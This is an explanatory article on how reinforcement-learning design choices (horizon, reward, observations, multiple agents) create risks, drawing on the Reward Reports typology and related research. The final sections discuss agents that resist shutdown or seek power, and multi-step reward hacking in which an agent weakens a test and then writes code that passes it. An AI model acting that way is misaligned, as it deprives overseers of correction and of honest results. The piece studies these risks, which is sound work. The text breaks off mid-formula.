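# Risks from Reinforcement-Learning Design Choices: Planning Horizon, Rewards, Information and Multiple Agents

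## What does a designer decide before a reinforcement-learning system starts to learn?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a software system called an agent observes its situation, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used RL to train game-playing programs, robots and the large language models behind current chatbots, and researchers have studied it for video recommendation, traffic control, power grids and drug dosing. RL suits problems where people can score the outcome but can't specify the right behavior in advance.

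Before learning begins, designers have to write a specification, a formal statement of what the agent can observe, what it can do, what earns reward, and how far ahead reward counts. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argued that the particular risks of reinforcement learning begin here, with how designers frame the task. With ordinary machine learning, they wrote, the main worry is instead a bad output, such as an unfair decision about a loan or a job.

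### The loop of observation, action and reward

The white paper explains RL with a hypothetical video app. A video plays as soon as the user opens the app, and another follows when the user swipes to skip it or watches it to the end. The agent's action each time is to choose which video to play. Its observation is the user's history of watched and skipped videos. The policy is the rule for choosing the next video based on that history.

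An engineer could write the policy by hand. Gilbert and colleagues suggest a simple one that shows recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. However, the user may tire of that topic, and the policy will never reveal what else they might have liked.

With RL the engineer writes less. They choose the general form of the policy, a function that maps a long list of timestamped topics and watch percentages to a video. They also choose a reward, most naturally total watch time. The agent then recommends videos, measures how long the user watches, and changes the function's parameters so that picks followed by long viewing become more likely. An agent that always picked the topic with the best record so far would never learn that a fan of cooking videos also likes woodworking, so a good algorithm divides its picks between exploring new topics and exploiting what it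 already knows.

Suppose the agent picks a cycling video and the user watches 40 seconds of it. The reward for that step is 40, the history grows by one entry, and the agent picks again. The user skips the next video after 5 seconds and watches the one after that for 60. The agent's aim is to make the total large, and the formula for that total is the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

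Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the last step that counts. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the three videos give a return of 40 + 5 + 60 = 105 seconds. With any smaller value, a second spent on the third video counts for less than a second spent on the first. Together, $H$ and $\gamma$ set the planning horizon, which is how far ahead rewards matter when the agent learns to choose an action.

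Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is "expected" because users are unpredictable and the policy itself usually chooses actions partly at random. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to the white paper, therefore define a policy as a map from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions.

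### What the agent needs to know

The observation is what the agent receives. The state is everything that someone would need in order to predict what happens next, and the two can differ a great deal. Most of the theory of RL rests on an assumption about the state, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, \dots, s_t, a_0, \dots, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Once the current state $s_t$ and the current action $a_t$ are known, knowing the past does not improve the prediction of what happens next. A problem that has this property is called a Markov decision process. A moving car comes close, since its position, its velocity and the forces on it determine where it goes next, regardless of the route it took. Learning is much easier when the property holds, because the agent can choose the best action from the current state alone and does not have to learn a separate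 response to every possible past.

To predict a user's next swipe, a video app's state would have to include the user's tiredness, mood and whatever a friend sent them a minute ago, but the app records none of this. Designers therefore commonly approximate the state with the most recent observations, so that $s_t = [o_{t-h}, \dots, o_t]$ for some window length $h$. They choose $h$ by guessing how much of the past matters. If $h$ is 20 and two users have identical histories for the last twenty videos, the app cannot tell whether one has just sat down and the other has been scrolling for four hours and is about to fall asleep.

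A designer can also model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a true state exists and the agent sees only part of it. This describes the agent's situation more accurately but doesn't give it the missing information. Gilbert and colleagues warn that when an agent's observations contain too little information to predict how its surroundings will behave, the results range from surprising performance to total failure.

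### How acting differs from predicting

Most machine learning in commercial use has been supervised learning, which learns from examples with known answers, called labels. For the video app, each example would be a past viewing, described by the video's length, topic and popularity, and the label would be the number of seconds the user watched. The model's guesses don't change the labels. If the model guesses 50 seconds and the label is 40, training adjusts the model to reduce the error of 10.

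RL has no label for the right video. The goal is now to maximize watch time rather than predict it, and each video the agent picks affects what data it collects next. An agent that never shows woodworking videos collects no data on them, and if it shows fifty cooking videos in a row, its data comes from a user who is tired of cooking.

The boundary between supervised learning and RL is blurry. In their paper on Reward Reports, Gilbert and colleagues treat supervised learning as a special case of RL in which accuracy is the reward and the horizon is one step. Contextual bandits, which are common in targeted advertising, fall between supervised learning and full RL. A bandit algorithm receives a context (this user, this page), picks an advertisement, and learns from whether the user clicks. It explores, as any RL agent does, but its designers assume that today's advertisement has no effect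 on tomorrow's contexts, so it does not need to plan.

Engineers also retrain some supervised models on data that the models' own recommendations helped to produce. The white paper's example is a recommender that predicts clicks from a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail. The face may predict clicks very well at first, but once the recommender relies on it, makers of poor videos add celebrities to their thumbnails and the prediction gets worse. The system uses no RL algorithm, yet it acts on its surroundings, gathers the results and changes in response. Gilbert and colleagues call the wider pattern "human-driven RL" because engineers, rather than an algorithm, close the feedback loop, and they extend their analysis of risk to it.

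The extension is reasonable, but it makes evidence harder to interpret. According to the white paper, the large social media sites of the time relied mostly on supervised models. In many digital applications, hand-designed rules turned predictions into recommendations, and the largest models could retrain at most once a day. Harm from such a site is good evidence about what happens when a company optimizes watch time in a loop, but much weaker evidence about agents that learn to plan many steps ahead.

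### How language models fit the same terms

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant, and much of this stage is now RL. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with openly available weights, presents RL as a highlight of the model's post-training.

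The older technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems. People see pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer in each. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward function is therefore learned, and it includes any mistakes the reward model makes. Human choices are still used in model development. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of the workers the company engages.

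*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models responding to a prompt as a decision process with a single step. The state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode then ends, so the horizon is 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. This specification leaves out whatever the user types next, although real conversations continue and that message depends on what the model just wrote.

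A newer kind of reward comes from automatic checks. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), one experiment used test-based rewards of 0 or 1 on 5,639 training tasks from 1,667 code repositories, and the model made 16 attempts at a task. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.25. A simple method subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for every success and −0.25 for every failure. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

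Automatic checks have made it practical to train models on tasks that take many steps. A language-model agent given a programming task reads files, runs commands, looks at the output and tries again. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a sequence in which the first observation is the task prompt, each action is a tool call or a reply, and each later observation is what the environment returns. One reward arrives when the task ends and is assigned to the last token, while every earlier token gets zero. An agent that edits twelve files and breaks one of them gets the same 0 as an agent that breaks all twelve, and the reward doesn't identify the bad edit. Designers can add smaller rewards for progress along the way, as Zhang and colleagues note, but they then have to decide what counts as progress.

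| Element | Video app | Chatbot trained on preferences | Coding agent trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Whatever shapes the viewer's next reaction | The prompt | All the files, programs and services involved |
| Observation | Videos watched and skipped | The prompt | The instruction and the tool outputs so far |
| Action | The next video | One whole response | A tool call or a reply |
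| Reward | Seconds watched | The reward model's score | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon | Open: one video, a session, a year | One step | Until the task ends or the turns run out |

The last two columns differ greatly, but the same mathematics describes both. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats a single response as a special case of a longer interaction, so one objective covers both, with the horizon as a variable. It adds that many agent tasks are only partly observable, which was also the video app's problem. A coding agent, for example, sees the files it has opened and has to guess at the rest.

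Teams set the details differently. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) counts one complete response as one action, caps the number of turns and discounts later rewards. By contrast, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does not discount its end-of-task reward. For tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, *Explore More, Drift Less* allowed 50 turns in training and up to 100 in some tests.

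The planning horizon sets how much future reward counts in training, while a chatbot's context window limits how much past text the model can read. Gilbert and colleagues confuse the two when they map RL terms onto chatbots and gloss the context window as the model's "time horizon". An engineer could train a model with a million-token context window, like the one *Kimi K3* describes, on single responses, with a planning horizon of one step. Choosing the length of the context window is part of deciding what information the system receives.

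### Four decisions on the video app

However good the video app's learning algorithm is, people have already made four decisions that the agent cannot influence.

The designer decides the horizon, which is the period the return covers. For a video app, that might be the next video only, the whole evening, or the whole year, including the days when the user does not open the app. Gilbert and colleagues stress that the designer must make this choice, often without precedent.

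The designer decides what the system is rewarded for. A video recommender could be rewarded for watch time, which is easy to log, unlike enjoyment. Rewarding it for completed videos, likes or answers to an occasional survey would train a different policy in each case, even with the same users. Each of these rewards can be open to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

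Next, the designer decides what information the agent observes and which actions it can take. The agent observes the user's viewing history, and it might also observe the hour of the night, the user's age, or what they do in other apps. Each addition gives the agent more to predict with but reduces the user's privacy. For the actions, the designer lists the videos the agent may pick from and decides whether "play nothing" is an option.

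The last decision is how to treat other learners. Language-model developers sometimes make this choice explicitly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that delegates parts of a job to sub-agents. During training, its developers froze the sub-agents and updated only the orchestrator, the part that delegates. For the video app, a second algorithm may be learning which advertisements to insert between videos, a rival app may be training on the same users, and video makers study what the recommender picks and adjust what they film. The designers can train the advertising system jointly with the recommender or hold it fixed. They can't do this with the rival app or the video makers, so they must decide whether to model them.

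## How does the four-part typology connect design choices to harms?

Gilbert, Dean, Zick and Lambert named each of those four decisions and paired it with a risk. They published their white paper in February 2022 and wrote it mainly for trade regulators, standards agencies and civil-society groups. They wanted the designers of safety-critical systems to become more like civil engineers, whom public authorities certify before trusting them with infrastructure. Gilbert had a doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology, Dean was a computer scientist at Cornell, Lambert was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Zick was an AI ethics researcher studying law at Harvard.

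The paper traces RL's risks to the specification, so it argues that testing a finished system's outputs comes too late if nobody has examined the specification first. For example, before an automated car can learn to drive well, someone may have to define good traffic flow, and the car will then learn whatever that definition rewards. The paper therefore calls for examining the specification before deployment as well as testing behavior afterward.

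The later tests remain necessary because nobody could certify a system from its specification alone. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of RL with neural networks, point out that it can be difficult to predict what behavior a given reward will produce.

### Three kinds of feedback

The four choices rest on a distinction between three feedback loops, which the paper explains with a thermostat. In control feedback, a fixed policy responds to what it observes. A thermostat that turns the furnace on at 19°C and off at 21°C never changes its rule, but it keeps the house warm through a cold snap by reacting to the temperature it measures. Cruise control in a car works the same way.

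Suppose a smart thermostat records that the room drifts up to 22°C after each shutoff because the radiators stay hot, so it starts turning the furnace off at 20.5°C instead. This is behavioral feedback, in which experience changes the policy itself. A heating engineer could make the same correction by hand, but an RL algorithm does so automatically, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when someone starts watching violent extremist videos on YouTube and the system learns to offer more of them.

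The household adapts too. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022), a blog post about the white paper, describes occupants who change what they wear and appliances that use more electricity as the house gets warmer. These changes can alter the temperature that the thermostat measures, creating a slower feedback loop. The post calls this exogenous feedback because it runs through things the designer left out of the specification. If enough homes install the device, a whole region's electrical load may shift, and the thermostat's reward function includes no penalty for that.

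What counts as exogenous therefore depends on the designer. If the thermostat could detect clothing and planned over months, the occupants' clothing would become part of its environment. In their paper on Reward Reports, Gilbert and colleagues accept that designers could in principle include such changes in the specification, but doubt that this would work in practice, because it would require rich enough observations and a long enough horizon.

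### Four choices and four risks

The white paper's central table links each choice to a part of the specification, a type of feedback and a risk:

| Design choice | Part of the specification | Feedback | Paired risk | What the label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | Action space, policy | All three | Inappropriate flow | Information passes between people or institutions against the norms of the setting |
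| Defining rewards | Reward | Behavioral | Reward hacking | The agent earns high reward in a way its designers would reject |
| Pruning information | Actions, states | Control | Regulatory capture | A company's system comes to set terms that public agencies should set |
| Training multiple agents | Observations | Exogenous | Goodhart's law | A measure becomes less reliable once others respond to its use as a target |

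"Inappropriate flow" draws on Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness does not expect an employer to hear of it. A system that plans further ahead needs information from more places, which links this risk to the planning horizon. This is the least developed of the four risks, and Gilbert and colleagues left a full analysis to future work.

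"Regulatory capture" normally means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. In the four-part typology, the term also covers cases such as a fleet of automated cars so dominant that a city redesigns its streets to suit the fleet's sensors. A single test car that can't detect pedestrians is dangerous, but it doesn't cause regulatory capture. Pruning information leads to this harm only when the company also has market power, which isn't a design choice.

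### Companies that retrain by hand

The paper also applies the typology to "human-driven RL", in which engineers carry out the feedback loop by hand. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gilbert described RL as automating the routine in which engineers train a model, use it to make decisions, monitor it, and retrain it on new data.

The white paper's appendix works out the parallel for performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the thing they predict. In the celebrity thumbnail example, suppose viewers click on 12% of videos with a celebrity in the thumbnail and 6% of the rest, and the first rate falls to 7% once makers of poor videos start using such thumbnails too. At the next retraining, the model gives celebrity faces less weight. In RL terms, the state is the current mix of videos and viewers, the action is the model the company deploys, the policy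 is the retraining rule, and the reward is accuracy on the resulting data.

On this view, a company is accountable for its choice of reward and horizon whatever algorithm it uses. The translation also exposes an easily missed risk in systems that only make predictions. If accuracy is the reward, the company benefits when viewers become easier to predict, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that this may conflict with other goals.

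However, using "RL" so broadly hides differences that matter to the paper's argument. According to the appendix, engineers' oversight can reduce reward hacking when they decide how to turn a prediction into a recommendation, and contextual bandits are safer in one respect because they cannot plan a manipulation over a long period. A regulator would therefore want to know which kind of system a company runs.

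In *Three seasons of RL*, Lambert and Gilbert later tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing RL as a tool for optimizing behavior, RL as a metaphor for general intelligence, and RL as a framework in which "all deployed machine learning becomes reinforcement learning". The framework raises useful questions for a company that retrains its models every day, but it counts nearly every deployed model as RL.

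### Do the classes overlap?

The typology's categories overlap, and Goodhart's law is the clearest case. The table lists it under training multiple agents, but Gilbert and colleagues' classic example is a news feed that relies on predicted clicks until clickbait makes clicks a worse sign of value. This can happen with only one learning system and one bad proxy, so the example fits just as well under defining rewards.

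One could distinguish reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the proxy, from Goodhart's law, in which other people or systems do, but the white paper doesn't apply this distinction consistently. It even presents multi-agent training as a way for RL to address Goodhart's law, since agents can learn to anticipate one another's reactions, and then warns that such training may make the problem worse.

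A car that ignores pedestrians also appears in two classes. In the white paper, the cause is pruning, because the designer left pedestrians out of what the car observes. In the Montreal summary, Gilbert instead blames a reward that covers only collisions with other cars. Either mistake is enough to cause the failure, because the car needs sensors to tell when to brake for pedestrians and a penalty for hitting them to give it a reason to brake.

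The horizon and the reward can even substitute for each other. Suppose the video app can pick video A, which the user will watch for 60 seconds before watching another 300 seconds of videos that evening. Or it can pick video B, which the user will watch for 40 seconds before watching another 400. With a horizon of one video, the agent picks A. With a horizon of one evening it picks B, because 440 is more than 360. But the designer can also keep the one-video horizon and change the reward:

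$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $V(s_{t+1})$ is the predicted total reward for the rest of the evening. With $\gamma = 1$, the new reward is 360 for A and 440 for B, so the agent picks B. A company could truthfully report a horizon of one step while its system optimized viewing over the whole evening. An auditor who checked the horizon but not the reward would miss this.

The four choices are still useful as questions to ask a designer, but they are a poor way to classify harms because two people sorting the same incidents could reasonably get different totals for each choice.

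### What the list leaves out

RL researchers often write a task as $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$, for states, actions, transitions and rewards, where $T$ gives the probability of each next state. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 72 papers on safe RL, uses this notation. The four-part typology covers $S$ and $A$ under pruning and $R$ under rewards, but it has no class for $T$. It also adds classes for the horizon and the other agents.

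The designer chooses $T$ only when writing a simulator, where an error in $T$ can do as much damage as an error in the reward. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that agents can perform well in simulation and then fail catastrophically outside it. They add that if companies can train agents mostly in private simulations, the public may get fewer warning signs before a release.

The typology also leaves out the amount of exploration. Two agents could match on all four design choices while one picks a random video 1% of the time and the other 10%. In a million picks, the first would show about 10,000 random videos and the second about 100,000. A random video usually does little harm, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues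 put such dangers in their own class, exploration risk, which covers outcomes that are worse than a chosen threshold and that the agent doesn't yet know well enough to predict with confidence. In their scheme, it is the only kind of risk that changes, and enough experience can eliminate it.

Two systems with the same four design choices can carry different risks because, according to the white paper, the learning algorithm also matters. In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed set of past data without experimenting. Gilbert and colleagues consider the resulting policy less prone to reward hacking but more exposed to changes in the world since the data was recorded.

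Designers can also impose hard limits. Google's RL system for cooling its data centers relied on a second layer of checks, with safety constraints that human operators defined. Such limits could count as pruning because they rule out some actions, but a check that overrides the agent from outside can still work when the agent has learned something wrong. According to the white paper, this oversight is important to preventing inappropriate interventions.

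Leaving out exploration and the algorithm could be defended because the typology is about the task the agent receives, while these two concern how it learns. That defense doesn't cover the simulator or hard limits, because a simulator defines the task during training and hard limits define which solutions are acceptable. Gilbert and colleagues' own template for Reward Reports is broader than the typology and includes questions about the algorithm, the simulator, and any engineering tricks with a surprisingly strong effect on performance.

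### Does each choice lead to one risk?

The pairings are best read as illustrations. Gilbert and colleagues support them with examples, don't measure how often each choice leads to each harm, and call their mapping a sketch at the end of the white paper. Their own cases don't always follow the table. In their discussion of social media, for example, a longer horizon leads to reward hacking. "Inappropriate flow" is also missing from their later tables, which match risks to industries and to branches of law.

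Their later writing pairs choices with risks even more loosely. In their blog post, Lambert and colleagues keep the four choices but only one of the four risk names, reward hacking. They add that exogenous feedback brings risks that "do not fit into simple categories". In *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a shorter version for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert lists the choices themselves as types of risk. In the 2023 version of the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues keep the three feedback loops but drop the four pairs. They write that researchers have reached "no consensus" on how to chart the risks of RL, and that a single specification may involve all three loops.

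### How other researchers sorted the risks

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the process something went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase to save time or covers a mess to avoid seeing it. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often whether the robot is meeting it. Or the robot may do harm even with the right objective, either while exploring or after moving from an office to a factory floor. These last cases fit poorly with the claim that RL's risks come from the specification, since a better statement of the goal would not prevent them.

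Unlike the typology, their scheme includes a test for whether a harm would remain with perfect learning and unlimited data. If it would, the objective is wrong. But they cover only accidents and set aside questions of economics and policy. Their scheme therefore excludes one of the white paper's main concerns, a fleet of cars that works exactly as its owner intended and takes control of a city's roads.

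Whittlestone and colleagues started from the effects on society. Their six headings are human oversight, safety and reliability, reward design, data collection, security and misuse, and jobs. Someone could misuse a system, or an employer could use it to replace workers, even if its designers had made all four choices well. Oversight can also fail simply because of speed. In their example, a system adjusts a building's energy use through so many small decisions that nobody could practically review them, even afterward.

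Neither paper treats the planning horizon as a separate class, and Whittlestone and colleagues exclude a full treatment of multi-agent learning from their scope. The typology's main contribution is to treat the planning horizon and multi-agent learning as decisions that outsiders should be able to question.

Work from 2025 and 2026 that applies or criticizes the typology by name is hard to find, though technical authors still discuss the same choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward as a design choice with scientific and ethical consequences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of a task as hard to hack, but warns that extra rewards added to make long tasks learnable can distort what the agent learns. It also describes AELA, a method that starts training with short episodes and lengthens them as the agent improves,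 so designers set a rule for extending the horizon instead of fixing its length in advance.

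## What goes wrong when the planning horizon is too short or too long?

Designers often set the planning horizon through the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate reward, a reward two steps away for 81%, and so on. These weights add up to a finite total:

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Engineers use the sum of the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ), as the effective horizon, measured in steps. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, these horizons last 1 second and 10 seconds. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003% of its weight when γ = 0.9 and 37% when γ = 0.99.

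In both cases, rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight. A designer who wants later rewards to have no weight has to end the sum at a fixed step.

Changing γ can change what an agent does even if the reward and the data stay the same. Suppose the video app can offer a new user one of two feeds. Feed A gets 10 minutes of viewing today and 5 minutes on every later day, while feed B gets 6 minutes today and 7 on every later day. B's advantage over A is

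$$-4 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is positive only if γ is greater than 2/3. With γ = 0.5, A is worth 15 minutes and B is worth 13, so the agent picks A. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 55 and B is worth 69, so it picks B. The threshold of 2/3 corresponds to an effective horizon of three days, which is also how long B takes to catch up with A in plain, undiscounted minutes. B may still be worse for the user, who might come back every day because the feed has changed their habits.

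### Two ways to drive badly

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate both mistakes with an automated car. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. If the horizon is too long, the car may learn to drive well below the speed limit, to save fuel or to prepare for congested intersections miles ahead. Other drivers may get angry or cause accidents as a result.

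In the stop-sign case, a car traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) needs 5 seconds and 37.5 meters to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s². If the car makes ten decisions a second, the penalty for running the sign is 50 steps away when it should start braking. Discounting reduces that penalty to 0.5% of its full value with γ = 0.9, compared with about 60% with γ = 0.99. If the car waits until the sign is one second away, it has 15 meters left and must brake at 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit for ordinary tires on a dry road.

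The slow car is a weaker example. It crawls only because its reward counts its own fuel and leaves out the drivers stuck behind it. A designer could fix that by changing the reward, without shortening the horizon. Both cases are hypothetical, and the white paper doesn't test either in a simulator.

### Is "inappropriate flow" precise enough to test?

The white paper pairs the horizon with the risk of "inappropriate flow", which depends on what information a system with a long horizon needs. The video app can predict what a user will watch tonight mostly from their viewing history. Knowing about their exams, a new job or a pregnancy would help it predict whether they will still use the app in a year. The user may have told a school, an employer or a doctor about these things, but not a video company.

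Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, set out in her 2009 book *Privacy in Context*, is more exact than the label. It describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it moves, so investigators can say which part of a norm someone broke.

Gilbert and colleagues use the idea more loosely, extending it beyond privacy to other human values. They don't specify which norms a long horizon would break or give an example of a longer horizon causing a flow that breaks them. The link to the horizon is also weak. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't give the system more data, and an advertising bandit with a one-step horizon could still use medical records.

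A researcher could still test the claim by training two recommenders on the same inputs, one with a short horizon and one with a long horizon, then altering a sensitive input, such as a sign of pregnancy, to see whether the recommendations change. If only the long-horizon recommender responded, the horizon would be responsible for that use of the data. Without such a test, reviewers can usefully ask whether there is an "inappropriate flow" of information, but they can't measure the risk.

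### Why a shorter horizon can produce better plans

A designer who cares about the distant future may still get better results from an agent that plans less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor used to judge a policy, $\gamma_{eval}$, from the one used to compute it, $\gamma$. It studies agents that estimate from data how the world responds to their actions, then plan as if the estimate were correct. The further ahead such an agent plans, the more errors in the estimate affect its choice of action.

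The problem resembles overfitting, in which a flexible model fits noise in its training data, because a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from. Jiang and colleagues proved that as γ rises, the number of policies that could be best under some set of world dynamics never falls. With γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if there are no ties, only one policy can be best, whatever the dynamics. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ rises.

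They then proved a limit on how much the agent can lose by planning with an estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of samples for each combination of state and action, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best at that γ. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it disappears when γ equals $\gamma_{eval}$. The second is the loss from planning with a flawed model. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the second term at least 100 times larger. Because $n$ is under a square root, the designer would need at least 10,000 times as much data to cancel the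 increase.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so actual losses could be much smaller. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions each. They judged every policy with a discount factor of 0.99 and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of 10 steps. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps.

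Newer systems that plan with learned models show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps a planner looked ahead on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the default of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

Designers can't choose the horizon just by checking how well a model predicts the next step. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on one navigation task, and the version with the smallest one-step error was the worst at long-range planning. The versions also differed in how much past information they received, so accuracy may not be the cause, but the result is still a good reason to test the plans themselves.

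### Do far-sighted agents keep their options open?

A poor planner gets a low score, so its developers have a reason to fix it. Some researchers worry more about an agent that plans well over a long horizon, because many different goals are easier to reach if the agent stays switched on and has resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this intuition in theorems about Markov decision processes.

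They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the formula averages over many possible reward functions. It subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect that reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move once to another state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

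A small example shows what the horizon adds. Suppose an agent can shut down and remain in that state forever, or enter a corridor that leads at the next step to a choice of three rooms, where it must then stay. Again, each state pays a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The probability that shutting down is the best choice is

$$P(\text{shutdown}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

With γ = 0, the agent compares shutdown only with the corridor, so the probability that it chooses shutdown is 50%. With γ close to 1, it compares shutdown with the best of three rooms, and the probability falls to 25%. With γ = 0.9 the probability is 27.5%, so a ten-step horizon here has most of the effect of an unlimited one. If the rooms were fifty steps down the corridor, an agent with γ = 0.9 would barely take them into account.

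The general theorems apply to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random. They concern the versions of that function made by shuffling its rewards among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many shuffled versions favor the action with more options as favor the other. Turner and colleagues proved this for every γ, but only for environments with symmetries they call hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable results are for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. For example, they showed that such an agent in Pac-Man would avoid dying immediately under most reward functions, even though most of these look nothing like the game's usual score.

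The best-known claim about long horizons is an unproven conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. The theorems they did prove assume a finite, fully observable world and an exactly optimal policy. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxed the optimality assumption with a theorem about nearly optimal policies.

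The claim about "most reward functions" is the most disputed part of the argument, since designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that facts about shuffled rewards reveal little about an agent with one particular reward. He also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that the theorems don't connect the two.

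In one of his objections, Thorstad imagines a designer who replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favor going to Dreamland. In the corridor example, with nine dream rooms and three ordinary rooms, a very far-sighted agent would go to Dreamland 75% of the time. Thorstad argues that either adding these states solves the problem, or a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behavior.

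Dreamland shows that the count of reward functions depends on how a designer divides the world into states, so the count can't give the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. But particular agents can still have an incentive to resist, and we can identify it without counting reward functions. For example, a coding agent rewarded only for finishing a task gets nothing if someone turns it off halfway through. Tarsney (2025) takes a similar middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little unless one knows the agent's goals or the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

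### Training with a short horizon and a far-sighted judge

If long horizons give agents a reason to set up future rewards, a designer could train with a short horizon and get foresight from another source. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Their method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high return through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, the agent might first weaken a test and then write code that passes only the weakened test. In single-step reward hacking, by contrast, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Multi-step hacks can be harder to catch because the early steps may look harmless or may damage the evaluation of later ones.

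Ordinary RL chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the discounted rewards that follow. MONA instead chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

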